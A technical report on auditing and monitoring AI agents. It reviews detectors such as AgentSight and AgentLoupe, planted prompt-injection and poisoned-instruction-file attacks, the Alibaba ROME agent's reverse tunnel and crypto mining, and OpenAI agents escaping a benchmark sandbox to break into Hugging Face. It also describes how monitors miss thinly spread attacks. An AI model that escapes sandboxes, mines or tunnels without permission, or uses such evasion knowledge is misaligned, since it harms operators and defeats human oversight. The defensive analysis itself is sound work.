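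In another run, the agent paged through a project's proposed code changes looking for a particular one, and wrongly concluded at step 16 that it could not be found. OAT did not flag that conclusion. An auditor who relied on the flags would therefore have accepted this mistaken report, after questioning the accurate one from the earlier run.

The scores were still useful in both runs because they rose gradually while the agent followed its poor plan. An auditor would do better to read back from where the scores begin to rise than to look only at steps above the threshold. Even then, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge, an anomalous step may not have caused the failure.

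### Separate baselines for each task or tool

If agents' behaviour varies too much for one baseline, an operator could keep a separate baseline for each task or tool, as Forrest and colleagues did for each program. A deployment agent's logs would then be compared with logs from earlier deployments, not with those from data analysis.

Some evidence suggests that this could work. In the AgentSpy experiments, Bühler and colleagues found that repeated runs of one task usually resembled each other more than they resembled runs of another task. But they gave the agent the same task each time, and users seldom repeat a request so exactly. TraceAegis also benefited from comparing similar behaviour. When Liu and colleagues stopped it from splitting runs into chains, its F1 with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.97 to 0.76.

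Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*. They studied attacks that make an agent corrupt its own memory, instructions or settings, such as the files that OpenClaw keeps in its workspace. They recorded system activity during coding, office tasks, system operations and general assistance, then compared a detector with one baseline for all four kinds of work to a detector with a separate baseline for each. Both detectors used the change in a file's size and the time since the last change of that type. Separate baselines helped only modestly, and the broadest detectors still flagged a substantial part of the legitimate activity.

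A harmful edit to a memory file can come from the same user account, affect the same file and change its size by the same amount as a useful one, so a narrower baseline that measures only these features can't separate the two. Such attacks are especially hard to detect, but a separate baseline might work much better when an agent that normally contacts two hosts suddenly contacts a third.

Baselines for each tool have a different problem, because agents acquire new tools. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on normal and attacked runs and then reduced the share of test calls that used familiar tools. When that share fell below about 50%, the detectors' ranking reversed. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely prevented the reversal.

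The detectors did worse on a different benchmark. None of those trained on the first benchmark ranked attacked runs above normal ones on the second any better than chance, although one detector did so almost perfectly when trained and tested on the second alone. These detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as normal runs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to baselines of normal behaviour. It still gives operators a good reason to test any detector on their own runs before relying on its published accuracy.

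Many coding agents also do most of their work through a single shell tool. A baseline for that tool would cover nearly everything the agent does, so the operator would have to split it further, perhaps by the program each command starts.

### Short histories and changing baselines

The more finely an operator divides the baselines, the less data each one has. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes this problem with AgentDojo, a benchmark whose runs contain only three to five tool calls. The paper joins 20 to 30 tasks into each session of about 51 calls and builds profiles for 12 simulated users. Its detector starts scoring at the twentieth event, so it would miss an agent that misbehaved in its first few calls. The detector was active for 61% of events in these sessions but only 10% in shorter ones of about 20 calls.

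Normal behaviour also changes over time, and Forrest and colleagues made no provision for this. A new model may prefer different commands, and an updated harness may rename its tools. Keeping the old baseline will probably increase false alarms, but if the baseline updates continuously, misbehaviour can gradually become part of it. The AgentDojo experiment includes a test of gradual change, in which a session starts with one user's usual mix of tasks and shifts step by step towards another's.

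TraceAegis can extend its profile with new runs, but by design it never discards a learned relationship between tools. This keeps rare but legitimate sequences in the profile. It also means that if one bad run gets into the training data, TraceAegis may keep accepting the same sequence until someone rebuilds the profile.

A cautious operator would therefore record the model, harness version and tools that each baseline covers, and rebuild it from reviewed runs when any of them changes. They would also run the old and new baselines side by side for a while and have a person review any run that only the old one flags, because the update may have made harmful behaviour count as normal.

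## Linking prompts to system activity: AgentSight and AgentLoupe

A baseline can show that an agent did something new, but not whether anyone wanted it done. To find out, an auditor has to connect the transcript with the kernel log, because neither record alone shows that the activity on the machine followed from the user's request.

Linking prompts to system activity involves tracing and judging. Suppose a process called `pytest` tries to open the credentials file from the worked run. Tracing means establishing that the process came from the agent's command rather than from a developer running the same tests in another window. Judging means deciding whether repairing a Python project was a good reason to open a credentials file. A kernel recorder alone doesn't provide enough information for that judgement. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling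 agents' actions, explains that such a recorder captures calls like `connect` and `write` but not actions like "send email", so the context has to come from the application. Rule engines such as Falco have the same limitation.

AgentSight (2025) and AgentLoupe (October 2026) both get this context by reading the encrypted traffic between the agent and its model. Both then give the linked records to another model to judge. They differ mainly in how they do the tracing.

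### How AgentSight joins the two records

Zheng and colleagues designed AgentSight to work from outside the agent's own code. It has four steps:

1. It reads the model traffic. An agent's program typically encrypts and sends its prompts with a library function called `SSL_write`, and receives and decrypts the responses with `SSL_read`. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to both functions and copies the unencrypted text.
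2. It records kernel events, including program launches, file opens and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent.
3. It joins the two streams using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call's arguments.
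4. It writes the joined events to a log and asks a second model to review them as a security analyst would. The model returns a written analysis and a confidence score.

If the harness ran inside the container, the command `cat /srv/deploy/credentials` would probably match on all three clues. If `pytest` opened a file 20 seconds into the tests, that event would match only on ancestry, so AgentSight would have to link it to the prompt through the earlier launch of `pytest`. Zheng and colleagues describe the joining step as heuristic, and AgentSight could confuse two similar commands issued in quick succession. Their claim that the clues together "definitively establish causal relationships" is therefore too strong.

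The worked run uses `docker exec`, so a filter that keeps only the harness's descendants would discard all four of the agent's commands. According to the project's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the recording command now finds container processes automatically. Operators should still do a trial run to check that `docker exec` commands appear. AgentSight also needs administrator rights, and privileged access to the host if it runs in Docker, so it shouldn't share a container with the agent.

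Another practical difficulty is finding the encryption functions. Claude Code and many other agents have a copy of the encryption library built into their own program, so AgentSight has to locate the functions there. It can't capture the model traffic of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so it reads the editor's session files instead. These files are useful, but they aren't independent of the agent's software.

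### A planted prompt injection

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight with a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in material an agent will read. They asked an agent to download and build a C project whose README directed it to a web page containing a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, read `/etc/passwd` (the machine's list of user accounts) and sent the file to an outside server, using a command disguised as a build step.

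The individual events in this attack look fairly ordinary. Claude Code opens `/etc/passwd` in normal operation, according to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, and agents often contact web servers. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the web page visit to the upload, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score, with the explanation that the agent's actions didn't match its stated goal.

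Two other case studies involved wasteful failures rather than attacks. In one, an agent repeated a web search with the same incorrect arguments. In the other, six coding agents delayed each other by locking the same files. The six-agent trace still contained 3,153 events after merging, so merging doesn't always make a trace short enough for a person to read through.

### Labels that follow files, processes and sockets

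AgentSight can fail to trace an effect back to the agent when the effect comes later, from a process the agent didn't start. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a command to the crontab, a list of jobs that the scheduler cron runs at set times. Cron runs the command an hour later. Cron does not descend from the agent, and an hour is far longer than AgentSight's window.

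Long delays also occur in ordinary work. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) studied 45 real coding-agent sessions and found 24 pairs in which one session reused something that another had produced. A rule that linked only sessions within ten minutes of each other found six of these pairs. The median gap before reuse was 8.8 days.

AgentLoupe reads model traffic at the same library functions as AgentSight, but it gives each new, independent prompt a number called a `chain_id`. This number is a causal label: AgentLoupe keeps it in kernel memory and passes it on whenever a labelled process affects something else. It uses three main rules:

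- A new process inherits its parent's label.
- When a labelled process writes to a file, AgentLoupe labels the file. Any process that later opens or runs that file receives the label.
- When a labelled process connects or sends data through a socket (one end of a network connection), AgentLoupe labels the socket and passes the label to the process that receives the data.

In the cron example, the agent's script and crontab entry both carry the label of the prompt behind them. Cron receives the label when it opens them, and the label then passes to the shell that cron starts and to the shell's network connection. The auditor can then use the label to find the prompt, however long the delay. The marks that Cui and colleagues attach to processes and files lead back only to the agent, not to a particular request, because their recorder doesn't read prompts.

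Labels can spread too far. Under AgentLoupe's rules, a developer's text editor would receive a label when it opened a file that the agent had written. The next file the developer saved would also carry the label, even if the agent had nothing to do with it. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording its connection to the previous one. It also stops older labels from replacing newer ones and blocks transfers from other sessions, while keeping a record of what it blocked. Users can also make labels expire after a set time. That would help limit the spread through the editor, but it could also break the link between a prompt and a job scheduled for next month.

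Labels can also disappear. Cui and colleagues warn that their file marks don't survive a restart, and that the kernel may discard them when memory is short. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably erase them but leave the malicious cron job in place.

### A delayed job and a poisoned instruction file

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two planted attacks. In the first, an agent installed an hourly cron job that opened a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker and runs the commands it receives. In the test, the shell connected back to the same machine. AgentLoupe produced 165 log entries covering five exchanges with the model, and the labels linked the shell and its network connection to the prompt that had created the script. The reviewing model reported the attack with a confidence of 0.95.

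The other attack used `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that coding agents load when they start. In one session, an agent wrote an instruction there to run a command when a user made an ordinary request. In a later session, a user made such a request and the agent ran the command, which only printed "hacked". AgentLoupe produced 126 log entries covering five exchanges across the two sessions. The label on `AGENTS.md` connected the sessions, and the reviewing model reported the attack with a confidence of 0.90.

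The `AGENTS.md` attack is probably more relevant to containers. Many containers run no scheduler, but a poisoned instruction file in a shared project directory can outlast one container and affect the next. The label could still be available if both containers run on the same host, but would be lost if each agent ran in a virtual machine with its own kernel, as in Docker Sandboxes.

Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight could not have linked either attack to its origin. The argument follows from AgentSight's design and seems sound, but they didn't run both tools on these attacks. They list such a comparison as future work.

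### Overhead

Both papers measured how much longer Claude Code took to finish three tasks with the recorder running. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. Bao and colleagues used five runs and also measured AgentSight on their own machine.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without passing labels on | Full AgentLoupe |
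|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 6.7% |

AgentSight's average overhead was the same in both tests, which is somewhat reassuring, although the machines and tasks differed. The figures for single tasks are less reliable. In the original test, writing code took 22.54 seconds without AgentSight and 23.64 seconds with it, a difference that a slightly slower model response could easily explain. The −0.1% for AgentLoupe also suggests noise, because recording events shouldn't make a compiler faster.

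Passing labels on seems to add the most overhead during compilation, where it raised AgentLoupe's total from about zero to 7.7%. This doesn't fit the paper's text, which suggests that compilation keeps the overhead low because it involves few exchanges with the model. A likely reason for the increase is that a compiler opens and writes many files, each of which may need a label. An operator whose agents mostly build software can therefore expect overhead nearer 8% than the average.

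The overhead reported for similar systems is comparable. Cui and colleagues measured 0.2% to 3.5% on a synthetic workload of process launches and file operations. *ActPlane* (2026) reports 1.9% to 8.4% for a system that enforces rules in the kernel and tracks the flow of data. The reviewing model may add more overhead, but neither the AgentSight paper nor the AgentLoupe paper reports what the review costs or how long it takes.

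### Missing error rates

The AgentSight and AgentLoupe papers both rely on case studies, and neither reports a detection rate or a false-positive rate. The researchers also planted the attacks themselves. They report no tests of the reviewing model on harmless runs, so a model that called every trace an attack would have done just as well. A confidence of 0.95 doesn't replace the missing error rates, because the AgentLoupe paper doesn't measure how often findings with that score are correct. The agent's own reasoning can also mislead a reviewing model.

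Tracing errors may also cause AgentLoupe to attach the wrong label, and the reviewing model may then judge an action against an unrelated request. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread, and they call for tests in which the true chain of events is known. Until someone runs them, an auditor should treat a label as a strong lead and check the individual steps, such as which process wrote the file and when.

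The kernel-evidence study is the closest thing to a measurement, though it tested neither tool. It recorded 4,047 agent sessions in Docker containers, some with attacks, and kept both the application records (mainly the transcript and the list of available tools) and the system calls. It then gave detectors one or both sets of records and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen session with an attack above a randomly chosen session without one. Guessing scores 0.5. On kinds of attack absent from the training data, seven of ten detectors did best with both sets. For example, XGBoost, a decision-tree method, scored 0.85 with both and at most 0.75 with either alone.

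Some attacks leave much clearer signs in one set of records than in the other. The table gives the average AUROC of the ten detectors on three kinds of attack that were also in the training data.

| Attack | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials to a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| A retrieved document manipulates the agent's text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
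| Hidden text steers the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

These results support collecting both sets, but they don't show that linking individual events to prompts helps, because the detectors received summaries of whole sessions. The paper describes linking events to single tool calls as a harder open problem. The best result on unfamiliar attacks, 0.92, came from a fine-tuned model that used system calls alone. Its score fell to 0.79 when it also received the application records, possibly because it overfitted to them.

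The study also indicates how many false alarms to expect from a reviewing model. In 1,871 sessions that used outside tool servers, some of which the researchers had tampered with, a general-purpose language model given both sets of records caught 73% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the other sessions. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, about one in 100 of the language model's alerts would be correct. XGBoost, which had been trained on similar attacks, caught 92% and wrongly flagged 3.8%, so about one in 42 of its alerts would be correct at the same attack rate. The reviewing models in AgentSight and AgentLoupe might do better because they receive linked events, but there is no evidence yet either way.

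### The cost of storing decrypted prompts

To link an action to a prompt, both tools have to copy what the agent sends to its model, which includes the contents of files it has read and the output of its commands. AgentSight's recordings can also include the headers of web requests, which often hold access tokens. eunomia-bpf advises users to treat the logs and databases as sensitive. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording prompts and responses optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. With AgentSight, an operator who leaves out prompts and responses loses the link to the user's request.

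AgentSight saves each recording in the current directory by default. That is often the directory of the project the agent is working on, and on Linux a user who owns a directory can normally delete any file in it, even one that belongs to root. An agent running under that user's account could delete the recordings, and perhaps read other people's prompts if several users share the project. Storing recordings elsewhere is safer.

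Stored conversations often contain secrets. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 of 102,233 log records, spread over 16 of their 45 sessions. The 208 high-confidence matches came from only five distinct tokens. Captured network traffic may contain even more repetition, because an agent typically resends the earlier conversation with each request. Deleting the message where a leaked password first appeared would leave the later copies in place.

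Some users supply these secrets knowingly. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), which describes 230,935 session logs from a security-testing agent, reports that users routinely paste live credentials into prompts despite knowing that the software logs them. Secrets can also arrive through a command's output. In an example from *SlotGuard* (2026), an agent listed the running processes, and one of the command lines contained a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The key was inside a shell expression that supplies a default value, so a scanner looking for a simple assignment such as `api_key=` followed by a value could have missed it.

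AgentSight and AgentLoupe also pass captured text to the reviewing model. If an outside company hosts that model, the company may receive secrets that the agent's provider never received, such as a password that appeared only in a command's arguments. Running the reviewing model on the operator's hardware avoids this, but a model small enough to run there may make more mistakes.

Filtering records before storing them reduces the risk. The prototype by Khan and K S leaves out messages, commands and tool output, and replaces any remaining strings that look like credentials. Its records of the 45 sessions contained no credential matches and took up a fifth of the original space. But an auditor couldn't use them to judge whether an action fitted the request, because they omit the request. Removing details can also weaken detection. In the kernel-evidence study, hiding network addresses and temporary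 file names, then retraining the best detector on the reduced records, lowered its AUROC on unfamiliar attacks from 0.92 to 0.76.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the prompts in a separate encrypted store that few people can read, and to delete them sooner than the labels and system events. Choosing how soon is difficult. In the sessions that Khan and K S studied, deleting prompts after a week would have removed the original request behind more than half of the later reuse.

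## Alibaba's ROME: a firewall alert traced to a model in training

Researchers affiliated with Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had to compare timestamps to work out whether an agent had caused a series of network alerts. They were training ROME, an open-source model that works as an agent on programming and other tasks. They uploaded their paper on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, and later revised it. The paper describes the incident in a few paragraphs on safety, which drew wide attention only in March 2026, through articles such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

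ROME was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in a sandbox, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. Each of ROME's programming tasks came with its own Docker environment and tests, so an episode resembles the worked run on the Python project. The main difference for an auditor is that a training system normally runs many episodes at once.

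### From the firewall to the tool calls

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers had noticed nothing unusual in their training curves, the graphs they used to follow the model's progress.

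They first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident and thought that either someone had misconfigured the controls on outgoing traffic or an outsider had broken in. An intruder was a plausible explanation because attackers often use hacked servers for mining. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports experts' warning that mining can be lucrative after a break-in to a cloud system. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents investigate break-ins, includes one scenario in which an attacker guesses a server's weak root password and installs a miner, and another in which the attacker gets in through a database server.

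But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their system telemetry and reinforcement learning traces, and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They then read the model logs for those episodes and found the agent starting the tool calls and code that led to the traffic. The task prompts included no request for these actions, and the tasks did not require them.

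The paper reports two serious acts besides the probing of the internal network. The agent set up and used a reverse SSH tunnel, a remote-access channel, from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. It also mined cryptocurrency on some of the graphics processors meant for training, which raised the team's costs.

If the agent used the tunnel, the first suspicion of a misconfiguration may still have been partly right, because a firewall that allowed only approved destinations would normally have blocked the connection.

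### Tunnels and mining as network patterns

Firewalls usually block logins from the internet to the machines behind them. A reverse SSH tunnel gets around this because the machine behind the firewall opens a connection to an external machine and keeps it open, so the external machine can send requests back through it. The firewall logs a single outgoing connection, and the requests inside it are encrypted.

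The main clue is a long SSH connection to an address the operator doesn't recognise. A `git push` can also use SSH, but it usually finishes within seconds and goes to a known site. The port number is weaker evidence, because SSH can use any port. Developers also open reverse tunnels for harmless reasons, such as showing a colleague a website running on their laptop.

A mining program usually joins a pool, a group of computers that share the work and the earnings. It receives work from the pool's server and sends back results, so a firewall can detect it by the addresses of known pools or the format of these messages. A miner that uses encryption and a little-known pool is harder to detect. Heavy processor use would also reveal a miner on most servers, but training already keeps graphics processors busy, so an auditor of a training server would do better to look for processes that don't belong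 to the training job.

Alibaba Cloud's *CWPP security alerts* explains that alerts graded "suspicious" may resemble routine operations, and advises customers to check whether the activity was scheduled. This is difficult with an agent in training, because nobody schedules its individual commands. For mining alerts, Alibaba Cloud recommends blocking the server's access to the pool and then checking for abnormal processes and scheduled tasks. Investigators therefore start with the network alert and have to look for the cause in the server's records.

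### What each log contributed

The ROME team needed four kinds of record. The paper doesn't describe their format, so the table relies partly on what such records normally contain.

| Record | What it contributed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall log | When suspicious traffic left the training servers, and what kind it was | Which program or episode sent it |
| System telemetry | What the servers were doing at those times | Why they were doing it |
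| Training traces | Which episodes were running and when the agent used tools | Whether those tools caused the traffic |
| Model logs | The tool calls and code that the agent started | What the code did on the network |

The model logs already contained the tool calls, but the researchers had little reason to look for them. ROME's training used more than a million recorded runs, too many for anyone to read. The firewall alerts narrowed the search to a few points in time. But without the model logs, the alerts could equally have pointed to an intruder, and the team might have spent weeks changing passwords to keep one out.

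An operator can make this kind of search easier by keeping the model logs in one place. The software that manages ROME's sandboxes includes a proxy that intercepts every request from the agent to its model, and each request contains the full history of the run. The paper describes this proxy as a way to keep training consistent with real use, but doesn't say whether the investigators used it.

### Matching an alert to an episode: an invented example

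Suppose a firewall logs an outgoing connection at 03:14:20 from a server called `train-07` to an unknown address. Three episodes are running, and the training traces contain one tool call from each around that time:

| Episode | Server | Tool call | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `train-07` | Run a Python script | 03:14:18 | 03:14:31 |
| B | `train-07` | Install packages | 03:13:48 | 03:14:40 |
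| C | `train-09` | Run tests | 03:14:19 | 03:14:35 |

A is the obvious candidate because its script started two seconds before the connection. C is the closest match in time, but it ran on a different server.

If the firewall's clock was 30 seconds ahead of the server's, the connection happened at 03:13:50 by the server's clock. Episode A's script hadn't started by then, while episode B's installation had been running for two seconds, so the investigator would have blamed the wrong episode. To measure the error, the investigator can make a harmless connection from the server at a known time and find it in the firewall's log. Clocks drift, so it is best to do this soon after the alert.

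Even if the clocks agree, the match is ambiguous. B's installation was also running at 03:14:20, and one of the packages may have contained a script that made the connection. To choose between A and B, the investigator needs a record of which process made the connection, such as the one AgentSight or AgentLoupe would keep.

Repeated alerts help less than one might expect. Suppose `train-07` always runs eight episodes, and each spends a quarter of its time on tool calls, independently of the others. The chance that at least one episode is running a tool call at a random moment is:

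1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90

If each alert unrelated to the agents has a 90% chance of coinciding with a tool call, ten such alerts would all coincide with tool calls about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The evidence of a connection would be much stronger if the alerts kept coinciding with the same type of command, or stopped whenever the operator paused the agents. The ROME paper refers to "specific episodes", which suggests a closer match than coincidence with any tool call, but it doesn't report how many other episodes were running.

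Timestamps on the server may also be false. In one *SecRespond* scenario, the intruder forges the miner's timestamp to mislead anyone reconstructing the order of events. The firewall's timestamps are safer because a program on the server can't normally change them.

### What the paper leaves out

The paper doesn't report how many alerts, episodes or training runs the incident involved, when it began or how long it lasted. It contains no log excerpts, so readers can't examine the firewall entries or the agent's tool calls. It also doesn't identify the external address at the other end of the tunnel or estimate the processor time lost to mining.

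After the incident, the researchers analysed the logs from their whole dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour they found into three categories: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. They then built tasks with hidden hazards and trained the model on examples of safe behaviour. According to Axios, they also placed tighter restrictions on it. The paper's safety section gives no figures from the analysis or for how often the agent misbehaved before and after the changes.

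It isn't certain that ROME was the model responsible. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* attributes the tunnel and the mining to ROME, but the passage in the paper refers only to "the agent". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* points out that the passage is in the section on preparing training data. At that stage the team used several other models to produce example runs for ROME to learn from, and one of them may have done the mining. However, the passage also mentions reinforcement-learning traces and describes the behaviour as arising during "iterative RL optimization", which fits ROME's own training better. The team could settle this by publishing the name of the model in the matched logs.

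### Other explanations and a possible reply

A commenter in *sfv's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package. The commenter argues that a reverse tunnel would be of little use to an agent already inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an outside attacker who wanted to get in and look for ways to mine.

This explanation fits the timing as well as the team's own does. If the agent ran an ordinary `pip install` and the package started a miner, the traffic would still coincide with a tool call in a particular episode, and the agent would have started the step that led to it. The paper's claim that the agent acted "proactively" is evidence against a malicious package, since it suggests that the researchers found more than a routine installation. But "proactively" is their interpretation of logs that outsiders can't read. A single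 tool call containing the mining or tunnelling command would be much better evidence.

Much of the coverage also goes beyond what the paper says about motive. The LessWrong post claims that the agent mined because it had concluded that money would help with its task. The paper contains no such reasoning from the agent. It calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning, without defining the phrase. Several readers took "instrumental" to mean that the agent wanted resources for some further goal, but it could also mean that the behaviour was just a by-product. Live Science follows the second reading, describing the mining as a side effect of training, not a conscious decision. To show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, the team would have needed to compare how often the model behaved this way before and after that training, or show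 that episodes with mining received high scores.

Another commenter reports that an AI-text detector classified the paper's account of the incident as machine-written and most of the rest as human-written. This is weak grounds for doubting the incident, because researchers can use a model to write up real events.

The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios. A comment on the LessWrong post quotes what it calls a follow-up from Alibaba, posted on X by an account named FutureLab2025, but it isn't clear that the account speaks for the researchers. According to the quoted post, the model's task was a security audit of a server with abnormally high processor use, but it "went off-script" and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The post adds that safety monitoring caught this at once, and that everything happened inside an isolated sandbox with no external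 effects.

If the post is accurate, the mining was a much less alarming mistake, and the task explains where the idea of mining came from. But the post is hard to reconcile with the paper. A simulation that only kept a processor busy would not produce mining traffic. The quoted post also doesn't mention the tunnel to an external address, which an isolated sandbox would not allow. The paper describes violations that recurred over several runs before anyone identified the cause, so the post may cover only one episode.

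In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 records of agent incidents against the most detailed sources available and corrected 76, usually for a wrong number, date or model name. They also rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a control that lacked only the supposed cause, and ran current models on both versions. The study excludes research prototypes, presumably including ROME. A similar test of the ROME incident would need the original tasks and copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. Outsiders can download the finished model, but the ROME paper's safety section doesn't identify the tasks that led to the tunnel and the mining.

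## Hugging Face, July 2026: finding and reconstructing an intrusion by AI agents

Once the ROME team had a time from the firewall, they could check their own model's logs to see what it had been doing. Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, had no such logs when agents broke into its systems in July 2026, because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Its staff learned whose agents they were only a week after stopping the intrusion. Until then, they had to work from their own security records and from logs recovered from a machine the agents had taken over.

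OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires agents to find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test containers could install software packages through a proxy, and the agents exploited an unknown flaw in that proxy to reach the internet. They coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions.

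### The stages and their traces

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that open uploaded datasets, for example to show the first few rows on its website. The workers run in containers managed by Kubernetes, software that distributes containers across a cluster, which is a group of machines called nodes. The table shows the agents' path from outside the company to its internal systems. Its last column includes both traces mentioned in the published accounts and traces that such systems normally keep.

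| Stage | What the agents did | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Launchpad | Took over an unprotected application for testing code, which a customer of the cloud provider Modal had put online | Shell commands in the application's sandbox |
| Entry | Uploaded datasets that made workers return their own files and later run commands | Uploads, requests to Hugging Face's public interface, worker logs |
| Remote control | Ran a script on workers that collected commands from a public dataset and uploaded the results there | Frequent downloads from and changes to one dataset |
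| Escalation | Used credentials found on workers to control a node and then whole clusters | Requests to the cloud metadata service, new privileged containers, refused requests for keys |
| Spread | Joined the company's private network and read source code | New devices on the network, downloads of code, a draft code change |

The remote-control stage would have been hard to find in an egress log because the workers' script contacted Hugging Face's own site, an ordinary destination for its workers. The frequency of contact was more unusual. OpenAI reports that the script checked for new commands every five seconds, or 720 times an hour on each worker, and that the agents eventually ran commands on 41 workers.

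The escalation stage left clearer signs. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still obtained one object containing 136 keys. New privileged containers and requests to a metadata service also match two of the Falco rules described earlier, although Falco loads neither rule by default.

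### How a language model found the intrusion

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses a language model to triage its security telemetry, and the correlation of several signals revealed the intrusion. The disclosure doesn't describe the model's instructions or how it combines signals. Elastic Security Labs' *Beyond Behaviors*, from a company that sells security monitoring software, explains how a system of this kind can work:

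1. The system groups alerts that share a host, a user or a session.
2. It turns each group into a short text with the details needed to judge it.
3. A language model reads the text and returns a verdict, a confidence level and a summary.
4. The system raises an alert for a person only if the verdict and confidence warrant one.

Suppose a worker contacts the metadata service, starts a program it has never run before and is refused access to a cluster key, all within ten minutes. The first event could come from a software library looking for its settings, the second from an update and the third from a badly configured job. The three events are much less likely to occur together by chance, and a model that receives them together can take this into account.

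How the system groups alerts matters as much as the model it uses. If it groups them by host, an attack spread thinly over 41 workers could reach the model as 41 weak cases. Grouping by credential would combine many of these cases if the agents used the same stolen key on each worker. Elastic also recommends choosing safe fields for the text. One good reason is that log entries can contain text written by the attacker, including instructions to the model.

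Hugging Face's success is evidence that model-based triage can find a real intrusion by agents. It doesn't show how reliable the method is, because the disclosure gives no figures for false positives or missed cases. The detection also looks less prompt in the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of the company's security produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised the alerts' severity as it should have, so the signals were not correlated while the attack was under way. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation came late, after the agents had reached the internal clusters.

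### From the first signal to the cut-off

The table shows the number of actions Hugging Face recovered for each day and the times given in noze's account. All times are in UTC.

| Day | Actions | Main activity | Known times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up the launchpad | 02:28, first recovered action; 04:01, first command with root powers on the launchpad |
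| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in | None given |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering workers, then clusters | 19:53, control of a node; 21:23, that node joins the private network; 22:43, administrator access to several clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code | None given |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up | 14:14, last recovered action, after Hugging Face had cut access |

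Hugging Face's disclosure gives no time for the first alert or the first response by a person. Signals from inside the production systems can't have come before the agents entered on Saturday, and someone had responded by the time the company cut access on Monday. The exact time of the cut-off is also unclear. The last recovered action came after it, presumably because the agents could still run commands on their launchpad.

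Hugging Face at first gave only the length of the whole campaign, about four and a half days. Dubach reports that it later added that the agents had been inside its own infrastructure for about two and a half days. The shorter figure is the relevant one for judging Hugging Face's response, because its staff could hardly have noticed commands running on someone else's server. Between 25 and 40 hours of those two and a half days came after the agents had gained administrator access to several clusters.

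According to the disclosure, the agents moved through the clusters "over a weekend", and the company has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that such a signal might previously have waited until Monday. Faster paging could have made a large difference, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one worker to controlling machines in several clusters. Someone who responded within an hour of the first command would have started before most of that activity took place.

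But the new rule pages someone only when a signal is graded as severe, and noze's account suggests that the failure was in the grading. If every alert on Saturday had a low grade, the rule would have paged nobody. Hugging Face says it has also improved its detection, but the disclosure doesn't explain how.

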